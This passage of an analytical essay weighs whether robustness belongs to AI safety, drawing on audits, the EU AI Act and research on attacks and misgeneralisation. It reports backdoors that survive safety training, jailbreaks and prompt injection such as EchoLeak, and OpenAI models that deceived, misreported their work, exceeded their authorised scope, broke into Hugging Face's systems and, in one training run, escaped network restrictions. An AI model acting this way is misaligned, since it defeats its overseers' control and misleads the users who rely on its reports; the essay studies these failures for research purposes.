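|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Distribution shift is a safety problem | Separate, related problem | Separate, related problem |
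| ICLR workshop | Robustness is one of three parts of safety | Worst cases come under robustness | Under assurance, so part of safety |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Robustness is one of four parts of safety | Attacks on models come under robustness | Separate field |
| EU expert group | One joint heading | Under the joint heading | Separate heading |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness stands beside accuracy | Under cybersecurity | Confidentiality attacks come under cybersecurity |
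| NIST framework | Separate characteristics | Under "secure and resilient" | Separate characteristic |
| Qi and colleagues | One joint heading | System security shares a heading with privacy | Shares a heading with system security |

Most of these sources connect robustness with safety, and most treat privacy as a separate topic. They disagree more about where to classify attacks. That classification can affect who works on them, because a company may assign cybersecurity to one team and model testing to another.

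A 2026 amendment has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Companies that break the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

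The Act leaves the technical detail to European standards. Tamponi and colleagues, who consider the term "robustness" underspecified, reviewed these standards in November 2025. At that time, the technical report on neural networks was the only international document on robustness that Europe had adopted. It gives an overview of assessment methods, but not the detail a company would need to show that its own system complies. A further part, then in preparation, was expected to add tests and metrics, but again only for neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms, separate standards for each field of use, and a public collection of tests that companies can add to. This would make the rules more specific, but somebody would still have to decide how much loss of performance is acceptable in each field.

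### Auditing a claim of robustness

A company that has tested its system still has to convince somebody else that the tests support its claim. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish between the claim, the evidence and the audit. A claim in effect specifies what Freiesleben and Grote's definition leaves open, for example that a classifier will keep a stated accuracy when its images contain a stated amount of noise. The evidence includes test results, logs and documents, and the audit is an assessment of whether it is enough to support the claim.

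They reviewed 74 studies to find out what such audits should cover, then drew up 43 requirements and put them to 128 practitioners. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers, which a company may depend on without controlling. This is useful evidence that practitioners find the list sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether audits based on it find failures that other audits miss.

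An audit's findings also depend on the auditor's access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish auditors who can only query a system from those who can inspect its parameters and those who can also see code, documents and internal test results. In the Uber case, an auditor who could only query the classifier might have noticed the changing labels. The rule that discarded an object's history was in the path-prediction software, and an auditor would have learned of the infrequent checks on operators only from the company's records. Even a thorough audit can become out of date, because its evidence may no longer describe the system after a change to the model, its data or its surroundings.

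## The case for keeping robustness and safety apart

Critics who want to keep robustness and safety apart argue that robustness concerns whether a system keeps doing what it does, while safety concerns whether it hurts anyone. They start from cases in which a robust system does harm. Suppose an insurer adapts the clinic's program to pick out patients whose claims it can refuse on a technicality. The new program works with every camera, withstands tampered photographs and reveals nothing about its training records. It is robust in every sense, yet patients would be better off if it broke down.

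### Four combinations

A system can be robust or fragile, and it can do little harm or a lot, which gives four combinations:

| | Little harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | A postcode reader that copes with any handwriting | The insurer's program |
| Fragile | The clinic's program, if it passes every unfamiliar photograph to a doctor | Uber's test car in Tempe |

The table shows that neither property implies the other. However, the clinic can tolerate a fragile classifier only while the check for unfamiliar photographs keeps working, so the check now has to be robust instead of the classifier.

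### Agents that keep their skill and lose the aim

The insurer chose a harmful aim, but a system can also learn a wrong aim in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent by trial and error on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far right of the level in training, so running to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over the obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

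They called this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent's skills carry over to new conditions but its intended goal does not. In 2019 Vladimir Mikulik had already proposed treating robustness of capability and robustness of alignment as separate dimensions. An agent that keeps its skill in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal can do much more damage than one that loses its skill, which usually just fails.

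This is a good reason to measure skill and aim separately, but not to exclude aims from robustness. The end of the level was a shortcut, like the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays, and the remedy was similar. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Under DeepMind's gridworlds scheme, the case would also count as a robustness problem, because the reward matched what the designers wanted and the agent still behaved badly.

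Emergent misalignment, where narrow training causes broad bad behaviour, is a harder case for the defenders of robustness. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as recommendations that AI enslave humans, or dangerous advice. The original model gave practically no such answers. The same training did not have this effect when the requests explained that the flawed code was for a computer security class, so the model had apparently learned more than a habit of writing bad code.

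Engineers normally want a model to generalise widely from a few examples. Here it did so, and the result was harmful. Someone who links robustness and safety can answer that the model's original good behaviour was fragile, since 6,000 examples were enough to undermine it. Both descriptions are correct, because the first is about how widely the model generalised from the new examples and the second is about how well its original behaviour withstood them.

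Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found a more direct conflict in 2024, when they planted a backdoor in language models and tried to remove it with standard safety training. The backdoor survived in the largest models. Adversarial training, which is meant to make behaviour more robust, taught models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. This made the backdoor harder to find and so protected the unwanted behaviour.

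### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-6.1 Astra over a similar split between skill and restraint. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI had planned to release the model in October for complex tasks with little human help. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted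 scope while letting it push through obstacles.

Persistence is useful when a model encounters a broken tool but dangerous when it has been refused permission, so a model can become more dependable at completing tasks and less safe at the same time.

A defender of robustness can argue that staying within scope is itself a behaviour that should survive a change of conditions. OpenAI built a test of this behaviour after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. However, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.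 Good behaviour in one test evidently did not carry over to the other. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The press reports give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse it was. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the withheld model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users.

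OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers robustness and alignment in separate chapters. The robustness chapter covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and prompt injection, where an attacker gives the model instructions that conflict with those it should follow, often by hiding them in material it reads. The alignment chapter covers whether the model stays within its authorised scope.

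### Whether robustness is capability under another name

If more capable models automatically score better on robustness tests, a rising score is weak evidence of work on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing*, their name for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They took dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, and combined them into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability.

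The measure they used, Spearman's rank correlation, is

1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If they rank 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test, the correlation is 0.9, and the test adds little to what capability already shows. If they rank 4, 2, 5, 1, 3, it is −0.3.

Many safety tests correlated strongly with capability. Among robustness tests, older ones that gave language models deliberately difficult or altered text correlated strongly with it, but tests of resistance to jailbreaks and to small adversarial changes in images did not.

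Earlier research on images fits this division. A network's accuracy on ordinary test images largely predicted its accuracy under natural shifts, but among networks trained in the ordinary way, the more accurate ones were easier to fool with small adversarial changes. The objection is therefore strong when applied to natural shifts but weak when applied to attacks.

OpenAI's later models allow a rough check. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. Capability also rose, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of training from that of capability. Resistance to jailbreaks can evidently fall while capability rises, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes OpenAI as calling it one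 of its two most capable releases for cybersecurity and reporting "regressions in jailbreak resistance", which OpenAI partly offset by adjusting when the model refuses. Three models from one company are too few to estimate a correlation, but they agree with Ren's result.

Robustness would still matter to safety even if the correlation were high. A program that misses fewer moles because it is generally better still harms fewer patients. Ren and colleagues' objection is about who can claim credit for the improvement, and whether safety researchers should spend their time on something that will improve without them.

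### Whether real attackers make small changes

Resistance to small changes depends less on capability, but it may protect against a kind of attacker who is rare in practice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers have to keep their changes too small to notice. Usually nobody compares the altered image with an original, so the attacker can crop it, rotate it or send a different picture. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of subtly altering it.

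They also noted that an attacker may not need to alter a photograph at all. The clinic's program mislabels 12% of new photographs, so someone who wants a wrong label and can choose among 20 different photographs has a 92% chance (1 − 0.88²⁰) of finding at least one that the program mislabels. For this attacker, the program's ordinary test error matters more than its robust accuracy at 8/255.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from practice in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. In their case studies, including one on phishing websites that had got past a commercial detector, attackers used simple, cheap tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues argued that researchers should describe threats precisely and account for what an attack costs the attacker and the defender.

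Tests with small changes are still useful. If an attacker can make any change up to 8/255, robust accuracy at that limit is an upper bound on accuracy against that attacker. Low robust accuracy therefore proves a weakness, though a high score proves little about larger changes. Attackers' current methods are also an uncertain guide to their future ones, because attackers use simple tricks only while those work, as when Dalvi's spammers changed their words in response to a changed filter.

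Tests of language models are closer to real attacks because the attacker's text doesn't have to resemble an original. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft patched after its discovery in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. This combines an adversarial input with a privacy leak, although the leaked data came from the user's files rather than the training set.

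OpenAI reports that resistance to hidden instructions of this kind rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would need about 18 tries for an even chance of success at the older rate and about 330 at the newer one. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can easily send 330 emails. OpenAI's test of longer conversations accounts for repeated attempts by counting the defence as successful only if the model withstands every one.

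Part of the evidence for better jailbreak resistance is weaker. OpenAI used attacking programs to write a fixed set of prompts against earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so the result tests more than memory. But the set, like AutoAttack, cannot adapt to the new model.

### Safety in a setting, and the difference between accident and malice

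Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that tests of a model alone cannot establish safety. Their example is an attacker who asks a language model for a persuasive email. The text can be identical to honest marketing, because the harmful part is the website the email links to. The model cannot tell the two apart, however robust it is, but an email filter or a browser can check the link. They concluded that developers should place many defences outside the model.

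For agents, Qi and colleagues likewise call for assessing the whole system. An attack that makes a chatbot write something misleading can make an agent run unauthorised code, and an early mistake can spread through later steps.

This objection is a good reason not to infer safety from a model's robustness score. The score is still useful, because an engineer who assesses the whole system has to know how its parts behave. Some harmful abilities are also easiest to control in the model itself, because nobody can add a filter to every computer that might run it.

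Security specialists have a further reason for keeping the subjects apart. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. If one photograph in a million makes the clinic's program fail badly, a clinic with 1,000 photographs a year can expect to wait about a thousand years for an accident, but an attacker who discovers such a photograph can submit it every day. Engineers who work on accidents can therefore use frequencies, while those who work on attacks have to ask what an opponent knows and wants. A single score for "robustness" would mix security, which on this division includes resistance to attack and much of the protection of training data, with safety, which includes changed conditions.

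The division is useful, though Lin and colleagues stress that a security breach can cause a safety failure, and vice versa. Some methods also serve both purposes. The median, for example, is barely affected by an extreme value, whether that value comes from a typing error or a saboteur.

Misaligned agents blur the line further, because they can behave like intruders even when no person intends harm. Mint describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". They include isolation, encryption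 and constant monitoring, which are all familiar from computer security.

### For which meanings robustness is necessary

Many people answer these objections by saying that robustness is necessary for safety but not sufficient. It is plainly not sufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on which of the four meanings of robustness they have in mind.

Safety does not strictly require freedom from overfitting. A program with an error of 0% on training photographs and 1% on new ones has a gap between the two, but it is safer than a program with 5% on both. The clinic needs an unbiased measurement of error on new photographs. The size of the gap would matter only if the clinic had to rely on the training error.

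A model needs to resist attack when someone can alter its inputs and would gain from doing so, or when training itself searches for the model's weak points, as it does with learned scoring models. Developers need to protect the training data when the records are sensitive and outsiders can access the model. A model trained on public weather measurements doesn't need this protection because its data contains no sensitive records.

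The claim is most convincing for changed conditions, because few systems are used only in the conditions where their developers tested them. Even then, a system that still notices the change can stop or call for help.

The claim is true of every system if we choose harm itself as the target. A system is then safe if harm starts low and stays low in all the conditions it will meet. But this makes the claim true by definition, and it doesn't help an engineer decide which kind of robustness to work on.

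There is also the problem of conditions that nobody has listed. Jin and Lee's *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025) accepts robustness as a safety net against known or bounded disturbances, but warns that certificates can make developers overconfident about the rest. Its formal argument compares the plan that is really best with the plan that looks best to someone with a distorted picture of the world. Suppose that person overrates the second plan by at least *c*, misjudges the first by at most *a*, and thinks the second better by at most *b*. The loss from choosing the second plan is then at least

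*c* − *a* − *b*.

For example, a plan that looks worth 100 may really be worth 40, while one that looks worth 95 is really worth 90. Here *c* = 60, *a* = 5 and *b* = 5, so choosing the first plan loses 50, however reliably the system carries it out. Jin and Lee call such failures inevitable in complex settings. That is too strong, since the theorem they cite shows only that one can construct a distortion with this effect in any setting with at least three states and two steps. They recommend controlled stress tests that continue after release, so that developers learn from small failures about conditions they had not listed.

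### Evidence that would settle the question

Part of this dispute is about whether the word "robustness" should cover data leaks and wrong aims. No experiment will decide that, but experiments could show whether work on robustness makes systems less harmful.

Developers could train four versions of one language model: one to resist jailbreaks and injected instructions, one to stay within its authorised scope, one with both kinds of training and one with neither. They would use the same computing power for each version and check that all four remain equally capable. Outside testers would then count unauthorised actions on ordinary tasks, on unfamiliar tasks and under attack. If training against attacks alone also reduced unauthorised actions on unfamiliar tasks, that would be good evidence that robustness and safety share a cause. If it helped only under attack, the critics would have a strong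 case for keeping the two apart.

The backdoor result suggests adding model versions that start with a known bad behaviour. If robustness training makes that behaviour harder to detect or remove, the training's value for safety depends on what the model has already learned, and developers should check the model for wrong aims before they start the training.

The most useful evidence on Gilmer's and Apruzzese's objection would be a public record of real incidents. Each entry would record whether there was an attacker and, if so, what the attacker changed and what resources the attack took. If there was no attacker, it would record which conditions had changed. Researchers could then check whether models that do well in published robustness tests have fewer incidents than equally capable models in similar use. The record would have to include failures that caused no harm because a person or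 another safeguard stopped them, or a fragile model in a careful organisation would look robust.
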